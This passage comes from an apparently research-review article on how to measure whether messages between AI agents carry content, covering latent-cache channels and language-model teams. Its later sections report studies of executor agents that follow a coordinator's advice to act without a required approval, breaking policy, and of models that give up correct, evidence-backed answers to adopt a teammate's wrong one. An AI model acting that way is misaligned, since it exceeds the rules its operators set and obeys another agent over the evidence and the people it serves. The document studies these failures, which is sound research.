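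*Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026) tests such codes by damaging the messages. The sender hears a sound and the receiver has to choose the matching picture, so the two agents never perceive the target in the same way. In a comparison version, both agents work with sound. The messages are strings of ones and zeros, or bits. To analyze their meaning, Pitzer and Mihai used ten-bit messages and allowed only one exchange. They called a bit constant if it had the same value more than 90% of the time and variable otherwise, then flipped bits of each kind and measured the receiver's accuracy.

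Flipping variable bits made little difference when the receiver worked with pictures but did more damage when it worked with sound, perhaps because these bits convey fine details of the sound that only such a receiver can use. Flipping them may therefore change a signal's content for one receiver but only its wording for another.

The messages also reflected the sounds' pitch. Messages for low-pitched sounds clustered together, while loudness had little influence. Traces of pitch remained even when the receiver saw only pictures. An observer who assumed that a message named only the object would miss this. But the clusters are evidence only of positive signalling, since they do not show that the receiver used the information about pitch.

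Flipping constant bits sharply reduced accuracy. In sounds for a heart shape, changing the last bit from 0 to 1 lowered the receiver's accuracy to about 16%, no better than guessing. That bit was also consistently 0 for the other shapes, so it could not stand for "heart". Pitzer and Mihai conclude that a bit's role depends on the pattern around it, and that the code does not combine separate meaningful parts the way a phrase like "red square" does.

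They also conclude that constant bits carry the most information about which object the sender means. This is doubtful, at least for the last bit in the heart messages, because a bit that is nearly always 0, whatever the object, gives a receiver almost no information about which object to choose. Flipping it may do damage because it creates a message unlike any the receiver met in training. A person might be equally confused by a foreign letter in the middle of a familiar word, even if they had never learned anything from that letter's absence.

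Flipping bits reveals what the receiver is sensitive to, which may differ from what the code conveys. Replacing the whole message with one the sender produced for a different object avoids this problem, because the receiver gets a familiar kind of message. If the receiver then chooses that other object, it has used the message's content.

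## Replacing messages between trained agents and in latent channels

A different message may only shift the probabilities of a receiver's actions, for example by making it somewhat more likely to turn left. Lowe and colleagues designed the causal influence of communication (CIC) to capture such shifts. The experimenter feeds the receiver each possible message in turn, holding everything else it perceives fixed, and records the probability it assigns to each action. An ethologist would need many trials to estimate these probabilities, but a trained network computes them every time it acts.

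### How far a message moves the receiver

For a single situation,

CIC = Σ p(m) × p(a | m) × log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

The sum runs over every pair of message *m* and action *a*. p(m) is how often the sender sends that message in this situation, and p(a | m) is the receiver's probability of taking the action after receiving it. p(a) is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how often the sender sends each message. The result is zero if no message changes the receiver's choice. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The experimenter repeats the calculation in many situations and averages the results.

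Suppose the sender uses messages A and B equally often, and the receiver goes left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B. Its average chance of going left is then 0.6, and

influence of A = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

influence of B = 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.184

CIC = 0.5 × 0.226 + 0.5 × 0.184 ≈ 0.205 nats

If the message always determined the action, the figure would be log 2, or about 0.693.

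In a second, equally common situation, the receiver goes left with probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. The influence within each situation is still 0.205 nats. When both situations are pooled, however, the receiver goes left 60% of the time after either message, so instantaneous coordination can miss real listening. CIC avoids this error by comparing messages within each situation before averaging.

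Lowe and colleagues applied the measure to the agents whose messages had matched their actions even when nobody received them:

| Actions | Possible messages | Lowest possible CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

The lowest possible score in this table is the logarithm of the number of messages, although the published formula gives zero when messages have no effect. The calculation probably averaged over messages where the formula sums over them, which would raise every score by that logarithm. If so, the true averages are about 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats.

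The 2% margin is larger than it looks because it is a percentage of the inflated floor. In the smallest games, it allows a CIC of up to 0.028 nats. If two messages were equally common, and the receiver went left 39% of the time after one and 61% of the time after the other, the CIC would be only 0.024 nats and the messages would count as having almost no effect. The results therefore show that influence was weak in most games, but not that it was absent.

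### Rare messages and rare moments of influence

CIC weights each message by how often the sender sends it, so it can be low even when the receiver is very responsive. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) describes a sender that almost always sends *u* and rarely *v*, and a receiver that repeats whatever it hears. If the sender sends *u* 99% of the time, CIC is only about 0.056 nats, even though the message completely determines the reply.

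Their own measure, message effect, compares the receiver's response to the actual message with its average response to replacements drawn evenly from all possible messages. In the example, this gives *u* an effect of 0.693 nats. CIC indicates how much the sender's usual variation affects the receiver, while message effect indicates how much the receiver would respond if the sender said something else. Message effect has its own weakness, because the receiver may never have learned to handle messages that the sender never sends.

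This problem may have lowered the scores of Lowe and colleagues' agents in the larger games. In the smallest games, a sender's messages varied about as much as if it used three of the four symbols equally often, so the receiver had plenty of variation to respond to. In the largest, they varied only as much as if it used two or three of the ten symbols equally often.

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested their measure on a game in which one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. The agents exchange symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. Agents with memory chose correctly in 97.4% of games when they could communicate and in 88.5% when they could not. In 78% of games with communication, each agent sent at least one message that clearly affected the other.

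The researchers then made agents play with copies of themselves. Performance fell to 67%, well below that of agents with no communication, because partners had developed different codes. An experimenter who swaps messages should therefore take the replacements from the receiver's usual partner, since a meaningful message in another agent's code may lower performance more than sending no message.

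*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a closely related measure, developed at the same time as Lowe and colleagues' work, and used it to train agents. At each step, an agent earns its normal reward plus a bonus for influence. The bonus for message A in the example above would be 0.226, and the average bonus over all messages equals the CIC. The agents played two games in which they gather apples and do better as a group if they restrain or share their efforts. Agents that earned the bonus for their messages learned faster and collected more for most of the training. In one game, agents did best when influence was the only reward used to train their messages.

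Even in these agents, influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Listeners mostly followed their own plans and changed them when a message was relevant. An experimenter who replaced messages at random moments would usually see no response, so the moments when a message could change the listener's decision need separate tests.

One agent also learned to signal through its movement instead of the message channel. It stood still unless it was chasing an apple, so a partner that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside the partner's own view. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of honeybees. An audit that replaced only the symbols would not have detected this signal.

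Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must be useful, because the listener's actions are trained only on the game's own reward and it can learn to ignore bad advice. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points, agents that were more influenced earned more (correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in the two games). This is suggestive, but settings that help agents learn in general might increase both influence and reward. The argument also depends on repeated play, as the researchers acknowledge, since a speaker that lies loses influence only if the listener has time to notice. A language model that no longer learns between tasks may keep following another agent that misleads it. CIC would then be high, because it measures how much a message changes what the receiver does, not whether the change is an improvement.

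### The trouble with blank messages

Shutting off the channel seems simpler than trying every message, but Lowe and colleagues warn that a resulting fall in performance does not show that the receiver needed the messages. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those in their training data, so a receiver may break down when zeros replace its messages even if it never used their content. The researchers recommend training a separate set of agents without a channel, but this is rarely practical with large language models.

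Tests of latent messages show how serious the problem is. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, studied LatentMAS, a system in which several copies of one language model work on a question in turn. LatentMAS places the sender's key-value cache, its stored record of the text it has processed, in front of the receiver's own. The researchers delivered either the right cache, the cache from another question, a cache of zeros, or random numbers with the same average and spread as the real ones. They used 500 questions from each of several standard tests and ran each condition five times. Four of the results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

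| Model and test | Right cache | Another question's cache | Zeros | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical exam questions (MedQA) | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.2 | 80.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 0.0 |

On the medical questions, zeroing the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but a cache from an unrelated question worked almost as well as the original, with a difference of 0.4 points and a 90% interval from −1.3 to 2.1. Without the unrelated cache as a comparison, an experimenter might conclude that the sender had supplied valuable medical reasoning. For Mistral-Nemo, zeroing the cache lowered accuracy by 78 points and swapping it did not lower accuracy at all. On the science questions, zeroing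 *raised* accuracy by more than 7 points, so an experimenter cannot assume that blank messages exaggerate the value of communication.

Filling a cache with zeros differs from removing it, because the receiver still divides its attention among all the cache's positions, including the zeroed ones. This may weaken what it takes from its own text. Random numbers are an even worse replacement, even when their average and spread match those of the real cache. They are useful mainly for checking that the channel is connected, since a receiver whose performance collapses when it gets them is evidently processing what arrives.

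Swapping caches between questions avoids these problems, much as a placebo does for agents that exchange text. The receivers as a group get the same set of caches as before, so malformed messages cannot cause a fall in accuracy.

### Separating presence, content and a second agent

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) also examines LatentMAS. The audit compares four conditions, in which the receiver gets no message, the sender's message about the current question, the sender's message about another question of similar length, or a message the receiver generated itself.

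The presence effect is the difference in results between giving an agent a message from another question and giving it no message. The content effect is the difference between giving it the current question's message and giving it one from another question. The two add up to the total effect of communication. For each question, Zhang and Emu averaged the results over four messages from other questions, which reduces the influence of any one odd message. They also built in software checks, such as requiring the content effect to be exactly zero when they substituted the current question's message for the other question's.

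They tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The effects, in percentage points, were:

| Test and model | Questions | Total effect | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
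| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, another question's message lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 6 points, and the right content recovered about 5 of them. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. Communication therefore made almost no net difference. The receiver clearly responded to content, but the team would have done at least as well with no channel. A content effect can thus consist largely of avoiding harm that the channel itself causes.

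On MATH-500, communication raised the smaller model's score by 15 points, but more than half of that gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The effect of the message's content was 6.67 points, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 12.50.

The samples are small. With 60 questions, 6.67 points is four questions, and the MATH-500 results come from a single run of each model. The larger model's content effect on MATH-500, 1.88 points, is three answers out of 160. The interval for that effect includes zero, as do the intervals for ARC-Challenge. These results are good evidence that a total can conceal opposing effects, but they don't reliably show how large each effect typically is.

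Cheng and colleagues' larger samples suggest that the content effects on GSM8K are smaller. They found an effect of 1.52 points for the 4B model (95% interval 0.32 to 2.72, allowing for the choice of questions) and 0.00 for the 8B model. The studies used different questions and settings, so the figures need not match exactly. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test, Cheng and colleagues could conclude that the content effect lay within 2.8 points of zero, a margin they chose because the developers of LatentMAS had reported an average gain of 2.8% over agents that communicate in text. Zhang and Emu set a stricter margin of 1 point and could not show that any of their effects on GSM8K or MATH-500 fell within it.

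Zhang and Emu also measured how much changing the message altered the receiver's prediction of its first word. Large changes in this prediction did not reliably lead to better answers on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose even in runs where the prediction hardly changed.

### Could the receiver have written the message itself?

A message can have useful content without adding anything the receiver lacked. In LatentMAS, both agents see the whole question, so a message may help only by giving the receiver the benefit of extra computation. Zhang and Emu's fourth condition tests this by having the receiver produce its own message, through the same interface and with the same amount of computation, and then answer the question using that message instead of the sender's.

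On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 2.00 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though the interval includes zero. It scored 5.17 points higher with the sender's message than with a message about another question, but there is no sign that a second agent was needed to produce the sender's message.

With the larger model on MATH-500, the sender's message beat the receiver's own by 10.00 points (95% interval 2.50 to 20.00), but it beat the sender's message about another problem by only 1.88. The receiver's own message was no better than no message. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. But if a message about the wrong problem is nearly as good, most of that value does not come from anything the sender worked out about this one. Perhaps the sender's role or instructions lead it to produce a cache that helps the receiver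 with mathematics in general.

The same control would work for the payments team. An experimenter could give the executor the coordinator's instructions and documents, have it write a recommendation, and then restart it with that text in place of the coordinator's message. If the executor acted just as well, the coordinator would be contributing computation that the executor could have done alone. The coordinator's messages would still matter to an audit, because the executor might follow a bad one.

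### Agents that hold different facts

Content effects are much larger when the sender has information that the receiver lacks. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* tests this with models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of adding one word at a time. While both agents are still revising, the sender compresses its internal state into four lists of 128 numbers and passes them to the receiver. The researchers trained this connection for each task but left the language models unchanged.

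In the first task, each agent holds some of the facts in a chain, and the receiver needs facts from both. In the second, one agent knows which of ten codes is needed and the other has the table of codes, so the first must send a request and the second a reply. The third uses QASC, a set of school science questions with eight possible answers, each of which depends on two facts. Both agents see the question, but each has only one of the facts. The receivers' accuracy was:

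| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts (2,000 examples) | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | 63.6 points |
| Request and reply (1,024 examples) | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0 points |
| Science questions (1,000 examples) | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 34.0 points |

The 95% intervals are 61.5 to 65.8 points for the chains of facts and 30.7 to 37.2 for the science questions.

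In the first task, zeros, random numbers and the receiver's own message all left accuracy near chance. The receiver's own message is a different control from the one in Zhang and Emu's audit. Here it cannot contain the sender's private fact, so it tests whether just passing a message through the connection improves accuracy. Zeros did not visibly reduce accuracy, but the receiver was already guessing, so its accuracy could not have fallen much.

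The researchers also changed a single fact on the sender's side, much as Gould changed the direction that bees read from a dance. In the request-and-reply task, the receiver always gave the answer that the new fact implied. In the chains of facts, it did so in 72.9% of cases, the same as its accuracy with the original facts. Extra computation or a general change of state could not explain why the receiver gave that particular answer.

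In the science result, the right message raised accuracy by 8.2 points over no message, while the wrong one lowered it by 25.8. About three-quarters of the 34-point content effect is therefore damage from misleading messages. The effect is evidence that the receiver uses the messages it gets, but it greatly overstates how much the agents gain from communicating.

It is also unclear what these messages conveyed. In training, the researchers rewarded the encoder for preserving the label of the correct answer, and the sender could see the question and its options. The sender might have passed on only its preferred answer, say "C", rather than the scientific fact. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because every substitute came from a question with a different answer. Researchers could test this by substituting a message from a different question with the same answer label.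 If the receiver did equally well with the substitute, the original message probably conveyed little more than the label.

The timing of a message mattered as much as its content. On the science questions, one exchange just before the decision gave 87.8% accuracy, 7 points more than four exchanges along the way. In the request-and-reply task, one late exchange gave only 10.8%, because the second agent had no chance to look up the code.

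### Replacing part of a message

*LatBridge* replaces messages gradually. The system it describes connects two language models through a third, the Bridge, which makes it easier to swap one model for another. The receiver sees only a fixed instruction and the Bridge's output, not the problem itself, so it depends almost entirely on that output.

The researchers replaced 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the rows in the Bridge's output with rows from another example. They took the substitutes from the same branch of mathematics or the same type of household task, and matched their length and magnitude. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of foreign rows rose:

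| Receiver and task | Original message | All rows replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics (MATH) | 22.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama, mathematics (MATH) | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, next step in a household task (ALFWorld) | 30.4% | 7.5% |
| Llama, next step in a household task (ALFWorld) | 21.8% | 6.5% |

A steady decline suggests that the useful information is spread across the message rather than concentrated in a few rows. But a half-replaced message mixes two examples, unlike anything in training, and this may cause some of the decline. The fully replaced message is a cleaner control because it comes from a single example. About 7% of answers in the household tasks remain correct, which may be coincidence, since two tasks of the same type can call for the same next step.

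These results show that the receiver uses the Bridge's output, but not how much of its content came from the sender, because the Bridge also receives its own prompt about the task. A faster version builds the receiver's input directly from that prompt, without using the sender's internal states. Its accuracy is the same whichever model acts as the sender, and higher on average (50.5% instead of 28.7% on mathematics with the larger models). To isolate the sender's contribution, an experimenter would have to replace what the sender passes to the Bridge and keep the Bridge's prompt the same.

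### When the receiver needs the message

The measured effect of a latent message's content ranges from zero to 100 points across studies, mostly depending on what information the receiver already has. In GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, the receiver has the whole question and can usually answer it without the message. In the diffusion-model and LatBridge experiments, the receiver lacked a fact or the entire problem. Experienced honeybees likewise already have information that new recruits lack.

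Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation within LatentMAS. They gave the sender a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up password, and asked the receiver which name went with a particular password. They generated the words afresh for each example, so the receiver could not have learned them in training. As a further control, they used a list in the same format that did not contain the answer. They also ran the test on two other systems. C2C translates one model's cache into a form that a different model can use, and KVComm passes on only some layers of the cache, 11 out of 36 in this test. With Qwen3-8B as the receiver and 1,500 answers in each condition, accuracy was:

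| System | Right message | Another example's message | Irrelevant list | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

On this task, the model depended completely on the right cache, though it had gained nothing from it on GSM8K. With another example's cache, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing, because about 64% of the time it chose the answer that the wrong list implied. The content effect for LatentMAS is therefore 89 points against a misleading message but 76 against an irrelevant one. An irrelevant message is the better control for estimating how much the right one helps, but a misleading one shows more clearly that the receiver follows what it reads.

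In the C2C test, the right message beat zeros by 17 points but did no better than the message from another example, so the receiver learned nothing detectable about the passwords. Here again, a comparison with zeros alone would have looked like evidence of successful communication. This result covers one published version of C2C and one kind of task, and does not show that C2C's gains elsewhere are spurious. It does show that a channel can fail to deliver information even when the receiver needs it.

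When Cheng and colleagues also put the list in the receiver's own prompt, it answered every question correctly, whether the cache was right or irrelevant. They point out that perfect scores limit what this comparison can show. The receiver may have stopped using the cache, or used it without having room to improve. A cache that contradicted the prompt would have been a better test of whether the receiver used it.

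The same design can help interpret a negative result in the payments team. If swapping the coordinator's messages changes nothing, the executor may be ignoring them, or it may have found the same facts in its own records. The experimenter can add a task in which payment requires an approval code invented for that run and given only to the coordinator. If the executor uses the code in the message, and uses a different code when the one in the message is changed, the channel works and the executor can follow what it receives.

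## Hiding, neutralising and reversing messages between language-model agents

With agents that exchange text, Zhu used frozen messages to measure how often a coordinator's advice leads an executor to break a rule.

Each of Zhu's tasks has a policy, such as requiring approval before an operation. The executor chooses one of three scripts, which check the requirement before acting, act at once, or do nothing. A program runs the chosen script in a benign version of the task, where the approval exists and acting at once does no harm, and in a risky version, where the approval is missing and acting at once breaks the policy. Zhu counts successes in the benign version as well as violations in the risky one, because an executor that always did nothing would never break a policy but would never finish a task either.

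In the first 48 tasks, the executor could act safely without any message, because the check was on its list of scripts. Zhu tested teams of two agents (a planner and an executor) and of four (two specialists, a coordinator and an executor). Four models and five repetitions gave 960 cases for each way of delivering the message:

| Team and outcome | No message | Placebo | Real message | Presence effect | Content effect |
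|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, violations | 1.0% | 5.0% | 21.4% | 4.0 points | 16.4 points |
| Two agents, violations | 0.9% | 4.7% | 31.7% | 3.8 points | 27.0 points |
| Four agents, benign successes | 55.9% | 65.9% | 96.5% | 10.0 points | 30.6 points |
| Two agents, benign successes | 56.9% | 66.7% | 97.1% | 9.8 points | 30.4 points |

In the four-agent teams, content accounts for about four-fifths of the rise in violations (95% interval for the content effect 13.1 to 19.5 points). The presence effect is smaller, but a placebo with no advice still made violations five times as common. The successes suggest that this is because executors often did nothing when they received no message, and a message of any kind made them readier to act.

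### What the message recommended

Zhu's coordinators did not all give the same advice. In a follow-up with 959 frozen messages, Zhu sorted the messages by what they recommended:

| Recommendation | Messages | Violations with the real message | Violations with a placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 713 | 0 | 39 (5.5%) |
| Act at once | 219 | 218 (99.5%) | 21 (9.6%) |

The other 27 messages recommended doing nothing or fitted no category, and none of them led to a violation. Advice to act at once raised violations by 90 points, while advice to check lowered them by 5.5. The overall content effect averages the two, weighted by how often coordinators gave each kind of advice:

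(219 × 90.0 − 713 × 5.5) / 959 ≈ 16.5 percentage points

If the coordinator always advised checking and the executor were equally obedient, the content effect on violations would be negative. The overall figure therefore depends as much on what these coordinators advised as on how readily these executors obeyed.

Zhu planned this analysis after seeing earlier results and did not assign the recommendations at random. Coordinators may have recommended immediate action mainly in tasks where the executor was already inclined to take it. The placebo column accounts for this possibility, since the difference between 9.6% and 5.5% is small compared with a 90-point effect. In a smaller test, Zhu supplied the recommendations directly, and safe advice again lowered violations while risky advice raised them.

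The same model played coordinator and executor in each team, which makes the models hard to compare. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting at once in 240 messages, and its content effect on violations was zero. Because it never received bad advice, we don't know whether it would resist it. The effect was 31.7 points for Qwen3 Next and 20.1 for Nemotron 3 Super, although their coordinators recommended immediate action about equally often and their executors were equally obedient. The difference arose because Nemotron acted at once in about 14% of cases even with a placebo, compared with about 1% for Qwen. To compare receivers fairly, an experimenter would have to give every model the same messages.

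### When the executor needs the message

In 12 further tasks, the executor could find the information it had to check only if a message told it where to look. Executors completed the risky version safely in 14.6% of cases without a message, 22.1% with a placebo and 88.7% with the real message. The presence effect is 7.5 points and the content effect is 66.7, for a total of 74.2. Violations fell from 10.0% without a message to none.

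When the message gave the wrong route, the executors completed the task safely in only one of 240 cases, well below the rate with no message. They seem to have followed the wrong directions instead of falling back on what had occasionally worked without a message.

Zhu designed these tasks to require the message, so the gain confirms that the method can detect useful communication, but not that real teams often depend on it. Twelve tasks is also a small sample, and repeating each one 20 times does not provide 240 independent pieces of evidence.

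Each task allows only one choice, so an executor that chooses to act at once cannot first open the approval record, find it empty and stop. A deployed agent might have several chances to discover that the advice it received was bad, but also more chances to receive bad advice. The policies are unambiguous, and no human reviewer checked that the tasks were realistic. The 21.4% violation rate is therefore not an estimate of how often deployed teams break rules.

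### Wrong messages against good evidence

A stricter test of over-reliance gives the receiver enough evidence to answer correctly, then adds a message that may be wrong. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one agent draft an answer and another review it. The reviewer saw either the draft or "N/A", with or without the relevant evidence. The researchers tested five reviewers on five benchmarks: BIRD (database queries), DROP (reading comprehension), and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA (questions that require combining facts from several passages). An older model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote most of the drafts.

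When gpt-4o-mini answered HotpotQA questions without evidence, a message raised its accuracy from 33.1% to 67.4%. When it had the evidence, the message lowered its accuracy from 72.9% to 67.2%, whereas a merely redundant message would have left accuracy unchanged. Evidence made messages less useful in all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark, which is unsurprising given the tests of latent messages.

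To see what happened to individual answers, the researchers had each receiver answer every question three times from the evidence alone. They counted it as able to answer if it was right at least twice. Messages overturned 297 of 2,667 such answers (11.1%). The highest rate was 32%, for kimi-k2.6 on BIRD. Adding up the published counts for the four benchmarks other than DROP gives:

| Receiver | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected | Net change |
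|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 43 of 361 (12%) | 74 of 269 (28%) | +31 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 50 of 388 (13%) | 72 of 242 (30%) | +22 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 76 of 455 (17%) | 27 of 175 (15%) | −49 |
| glm-5 | 54 of 483 (11%) | 12 of 147 (8%) | −42 |
| qwen3.6-plus | 51 of 497 (10%) | 17 of 133 (13%) | −34 |

Stronger receivers were not clearly harder to mislead than weaker ones. After reading a message, they changed right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate, and they had fewer errors for a message to correct. The sender was also a weaker model than they were. When the researchers used gpt-5.4, kimi-k2.6 or qwen-plus as the sender, messages raised average accuracy on both benchmarks tested.

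The researchers then examined 82 overturned answers. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. A message that merely confused the receiver would have produced a wider variety of errors. The 82 cases came from four receivers on HotpotQA, including gpt-5.4, and one on LBMusique. None came from BIRD, where receivers lost right answers most often.

### Why a message one could ignore still does harm

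According to a standard result in decision theory, extra information cannot hurt someone who is free to ignore it. Let *e* be the evidence, *m* the message and *u* the payoff. Then

max over rules *f* of E[*u*(*f*(*e*, *m*))] ≥ max over rules *g* of E[*u*(*g*(*e*))]

A rule is any way of turning information into an answer, and E is the average over all cases. Every rule *g* that uses only the evidence is also a possible rule *f* that ignores the message. The best rule with the message therefore does at least as well as the best rule without it. Gong and colleagues call the assumption behind this "free disposal".

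In 13 of 20 combinations of receiver and benchmark, however, the message significantly lowered the average accuracy of receivers that had the evidence. Six of these results remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The largest drop was 12.7 points, for glm-5 on BIRD.

The theorem is sound, but it compares the best available rules. A language model applies the rule it learned in training, which may give weight to any plausible text in front of it. Instructions don't necessarily change this. In one test, the researchers told receivers that the evidence took precedence over the draft. gpt-4o-mini abandoned 17 of 64 right answers without that instruction and 16 with it.

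The theorem is also about averages. If a sender is usually right and the evidence leaves some doubt, even an ideal receiver will occasionally give up a right answer for a wrong one. The 297 overturned answers therefore do not prove bad judgement by themselves, especially as the researchers selected questions on which a message could only do harm. The drop in average accuracy is better evidence of bad judgement, though it might partly reflect a reasonable expectation that colleagues are competent. That expectation was mistaken on BIRD, where the sender was wrong 61% of the time.

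In many cases the receiver had clearly processed the evidence. The researchers examined 60 overturned answers for which deepseek-v3.2 or kimi-k2.6 had written out its reasoning, and nearly all cited relevant passages. One question asked which of two directors was from the US, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter. The evidence said that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. deepseek-v3.2 wrote down both facts and added that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but also answered Wang "for consistency". Written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but it does show that the model processed the evidence. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably stop them from abandoning right answers. On HotpotQA, it raised the share that gpt-5.4 abandoned from 15% to 32%.

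### Reversing the conclusion

Gong and colleagues also had another model rewrite each message to support a different answer, correcting wrong conclusions and corrupting right ones. Accuracy on two of the benchmarks was:

| Benchmark | Original sender | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA | Right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
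| LBMusique | Wrong | 11.0% | 8.0% | 50.2% |
| LBMusique | Right | 68.2% | 90.3% | 50.9% |

Accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark tested, which is clear evidence of a content effect.

The rewritten messages shared only 60 to 73% of their words with the originals, so the reasoning had changed as well as the conclusion. The researchers therefore made a minimal edit to messages that had been right. They replaced the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it, and left the rest alone. The table gives the number of right answers that turned wrong:

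| Benchmark | gpt-4o-mini | deepseek-v3.2 | kimi-k2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBMusique | 12 of 48 | 13 of 51 | 3 of 49 |
| HotpotQA | 9 of 81 | 10 of 80 | 2 of 83 |
| BIRD | 1 of 33 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 42 |

Four of the nine results are significant, those for gpt-4o-mini and deepseek-v3.2 on the two question-answering benchmarks. A stated conclusion can therefore change some answers by itself. The other five results are harder to interpret because the reasoning in a minimally edited message still supports the right answer and contradicts the message's conclusion. When kimi-k2.6 kept the right answer, it may have relied on its own evidence, or it may have followed the message's reasoning and ignored the last line.

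A message's reasoning can help the receiver even when its conclusion is wrong. As a sender on LBMusique, kimi-k2.6 wrote 87 messages with wrong answers, which raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.5 points on average. They lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could answer alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. Most of the wrong messages that helped contained the right answer somewhere in their reasoning. An audit that sorts messages only by whether their conclusions are right would miss this benefit.

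### Labels, timing and second attempts

Gong and colleagues tested whether the receivers were deferring to a teammate by presenting the same wrong HotpotQA drafts under different labels. gpt-4o-mini abandoned 17 of 64 right answers when the draft was labelled as coming from a "teammate", 16 when it was labelled as coming from an "unverified tool" and 18 when it had no label, compared with one when there was no draft. The label made no detectable difference to deepseek-v3.2 or kimi-k2.6 either, though kimi-k2.6 changed too few answers for a sensitive test.

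Changing the sender's label also had little effect on Zhu's executors, with violations at 22.2% instead of 22.7%. The executors chose a different script in 60 of 959 cases (6.3%) when the label changed, but they also did so in 14 of 192 cases (7.3%) when Zhu reran identical prompts. Without those reruns, ordinary randomness might have looked like sensitivity to the sender's identity.

A title that conveys rank may influence models more than a plain label does. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), a model answered a question, saw answers from six simulated peers and then answered again. When the peers disagreed, models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised this to 20.6%.

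A message might also have undue influence because it arrives before the receiver has produced its own answer. Gong and colleagues therefore had receivers answer first and read the message afterwards. Receivers still benefited from correct messages, but answering first did not protect them from wrong ones.

Models also change answers simply because they get a second attempt. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure. The figure was 44.3% for Mistral-7B but only 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and Mistral 61.3%. Qwen's revisions therefore depended heavily on what its peers said, but many of Mistral's may not have.

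Gong and colleagues gave every receiver the same two-step review, with or without a message, so that a second attempt alone could not explain a difference between the two conditions. Among HotpotQA questions that the sender got wrong, gpt-4o-mini answered 34 correctly only without the message and five only with it. The counts were nine and zero for deepseek-v3.2. For kimi-k2.6 they were four and zero, which is too few to be significant.

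### Messages between players in a game

In strategic games, how an agent should respond to a message depends partly on whether it expects the sender to keep its word. Economists call messages that are free to send and non-binding "cheap talk". Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents chose A or B at the same time. In half the games, each first sent the other a short sentence.

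The researchers measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced the average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B mostly alternated between A and B, and 91.5% of the Qwen agents switched at every opportunity. Messages also made A more common and raised average payoffs. The effect on switching varied widely, and in five of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, all with a social or workplace theme, messages significantly increased it.

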